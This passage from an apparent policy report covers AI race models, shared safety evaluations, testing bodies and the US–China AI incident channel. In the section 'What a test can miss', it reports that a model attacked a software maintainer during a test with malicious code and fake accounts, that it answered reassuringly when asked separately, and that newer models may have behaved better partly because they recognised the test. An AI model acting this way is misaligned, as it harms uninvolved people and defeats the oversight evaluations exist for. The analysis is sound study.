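| Model access | The most, because it can check | Something, but only for the models it can reach | The most |
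| Incident reports | Something hard to dismiss | Occasionally, if an incident exposes a banned project | A little |

### Agreeing on the danger

A shared test can turn an enforcement problem into an assurance problem if both sides conclude from it that the shared cost of haste exceeds the gain. In the RAND model, suppose the gain is 2, and two governments think there is a 20% chance that the cost is 5 and an 80% chance that it is 1. The expected cost is 1.8, which is less than the gain, so each would rather race alone.

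The governments then test a frontier model together for signs that it resists human control. Suppose the test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the danger is high and 20% of the time if it is low. After an alarm, high and low danger are equally likely, and the expected loss rises to 3. Both governments now prefer joint restraint, but each will hold back only if it is at least 67% sure that the other will too.

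However, the test has a 68% chance of raising no alarm. In that case, the expected cost would fall to about 1.2, and each government would have even more reason to race. Whether shared evaluations slow the race therefore depends on what the tests find.

Both governments also have to accept the result. If only one does, it becomes willing to hold back while the other remains unwilling, and both race. Chinese experts have treated American calls for caution as attempts at containment, so Beijing may well dismiss an American company's warning about its own model. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a test that Chinese researchers had helped design and had also run on Chinese models. Each government would then know that the other had seen the same evidence, which two separate national tests would not achieve.

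Evaluations are much less useful for showing that an actor is keeping a promise not to build something. They can support a promise about a particular model, such as not releasing it until it passes a safety test. But a government that secretly breaks a promise to stop training more capable models can submit an older model for testing. A government that kept the promise would submit the same model and get the same result, so the test should not change its rival's confidence. To learn more, testers would need to see which other models the developer has and what its computers are doing.

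### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Evaluation results that reveal how close two rivals are can lead both to take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

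The winning team's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to every team. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team won't try to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and the enmity between teams is e, that level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the second team has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the enmity were 1, the leader would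 choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing, even about themselves | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
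| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. If everyone knows everything, even a very capable leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. As capability becomes more important, the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Sharing therefore raises the risk in two rows of the table and lowers it only in the third, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners can easily decide the race.

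When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, that chance is 42% for two teams and 67% for five.

The highest score always wins in this model, so a tiny difference in speed can decide the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. Under its formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 10.

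Luck reverses the earlier result for many races. Public information still leads close rivals to cut safety, but distant rivals also learn from it that competing isn't worth the risk. In the main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, a state gains so little by cutting corners that even evenly matched rivals are careful.

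Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | American-Soviet missile race: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race was only partly an assurance problem. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the United States, believing that it was behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the initial rush. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, even after learning that it was far ahead.

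The atomic bomb suggests that a race becomes more decisive as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily to build one first and tested it despite one physicist's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere. Shared AI evaluations could have a similar effect if they showed governments more clearly how to build a decisive system.

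People may also take more risks when they learn that they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster but riskier kind, and those who fell behind turned to the risky kind. But in the models, a laggard becomes more careful once it knows it is too far behind to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports a result between these two, in which a laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is not very capable or its rivals are only moderately hostile.

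AI seems closer to the dangerous case. Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind the United States at the frontier, and the two governments are hostile enough to treat each other's success as a serious threat. It is less clear whether the race is decisive, because that depends on how much advantage a small lead would give. Rivals can already test each other's released models. In 2025, for example, the American government's testing centre evaluated DeepSeek models, which anyone can download. Rivals would therefore learn most from shared evaluations of unreleased models.

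A tester could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a model has crossed an agreed danger line and keeping the detailed scores secret. Even that would reveal something, since a model that crosses the line is probably capable. Secrecy can also make it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

Sharing can also be a reward for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions the pact is self-enforcing, because a side that broke it would lose what the other provides. A leader could share methods for controlling AI systems, or safe uses of AI in medicine, without sharing the model itself.

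### Who does the testing?

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests models that companies agree to give it. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, also relies on agreements with developers.

Ten members founded an international network of safety institutes in 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests so that results from one country mean the same in another. That could help them agree on the danger, but China was not among the founders, so the network does little to help the United States and China, the two governments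 that most need to agree.

Private evaluators now have deeper access to some companies than a government tester with an ordinary agreement would expect. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had received access much like an employee's. The company compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors, each within an agreed scope.

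| Body | Access | Independence | Power to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers | Government body | Publishes its own reports | None |
| CAISI | By agreement, or by downloading open models | Part of the Department of Commerce | Publishes its own reports | None of its own, though the department can use export controls |
| International network | Through its members | Run by governments | Publishes joint findings | None |
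| METR at Anthropic | Much like an employee's | Outside nonprofit | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto reports | No legal power |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Outside organisations | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | No legal power |

Evaluators embedded in a company can detect hidden models better than an institute that tests only what the company sends it. They may hear about a model that nobody has submitted for testing, or notice that a promised safeguard is missing. Letting them in can therefore be a costly signal, but only if they can see what an unwilling company would want to hide.

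METR's presence in both Anthropic and OpenAI is useful for assurance. If each company promised to slow down, METR could in principle tell each whether the other was doing so, without passing on technical secrets. METR would also know how far apart the companies were, and that information can make a close race more dangerous. A report on compliance alone would therefore be safer than one that compared their progress.

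All of this depends on the companies' consent. A company that would rather race can accept evaluators while they barely hinder it, then narrow their access when they get close to something important. If a company expelled its resident evaluators, its rivals would at least have a warning, as long as the evaluators were free to say so. A quiet change to an agreed scope could be harder to notice, and other companies would still have to decide how to respond. Amodei's proposal for mandatory outside testing would remove American companies' right to refuse.

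### Voluntary testing beside forced withdrawal

The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can combine voluntary testing with compulsion. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, the legal publication Lawfare called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

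After such an episode, a company has a strong reason to hand over its next model when asked, whatever it thinks of testing. Its consent is therefore weak evidence that it would have volunteered otherwise.

The government's power was also a poor substitute for a rule against racing. Export controls restricted who could use the finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones, and they did not apply equally to every developer. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework. Companies therefore couldn't be sure what would lead to a withdrawal, or whether their competitors would be treated the same way.

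The British institute, by contrast, can publish an alarming result but depends on the developer or other parts of government to act on it.

### What a test can miss

A company can mislead outsiders by publishing only its favorable test results, even if they are all accurate. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of failing each of ten independent tests. If the company has to publish all ten results, there is an 89% chance that at least one will reveal a problem. If it can choose which five to publish, there is a 99% chance that it will have five clean results to show. It therefore matters that outsiders choose the tests in advance and see every result.

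Even complete, honest results may not predict what a model will do in ordinary use. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted, and later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that telling the model the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, however, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so an evaluation that relied on its answers would have been much too reassuring.

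Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test rather than from being safer. The test could also have exaggerated the danger of normal use, because it ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Governments could cite those conditions to dismiss the result, or cite the fake accounts to support their fears about the technology.

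Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. Within that limit, a model that people use ten million times a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Developers also change models after testing, or connect them to new tools, so a test result can go out of date quickly.

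### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have so far focused on talking and warning each other. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States kept its chip export controls out of the talks.

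After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which use nearly identical words. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

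The channel is an assurance measure, with no limits on what the two countries build and no penalties. It is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, much as sharing inspectors' findings can stop a false alarm from ending an agreement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries therefore don't need to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities.

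The value of a channel for reporting AI accidents depends on how reliably each side would use it. Suppose that an AI agent from China breaks into an American power company, and Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate. If Beijing promptly reports 90% of accidents, and would also report half of its deliberate attacks as accidents, a report lowers Washington's suspicion to about 12%, and silence raises it to about 56%. If Beijing reported only half of its accidents, Washington would learn nothing from a report or from silence, because each would be equally likely after an accident or a deliberate attack.

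Prompt reporting will be difficult because most frontier AI belongs to companies, which are not part of the arrangement. A government can't warn its rival about an accident that a company hasn't reported, and a company might take days to understand what its own agents have done. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have also been unreliable. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

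Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major" military operations, and the second version would exclude many decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Compliance would be hard to verify because outsiders can't easily see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

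Neither agreement slowed the competition. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Department of Commerce further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government can want to avoid an accidental war and still prefer to win the race, so its use of an incident channel is little evidence that it would accept a pause.

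Cooperation on testing could do more to change that preference. On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention such assessments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Test methods fit that description best, since each government could use them to learn how dangerous its own models were without revealing its progress to the other.
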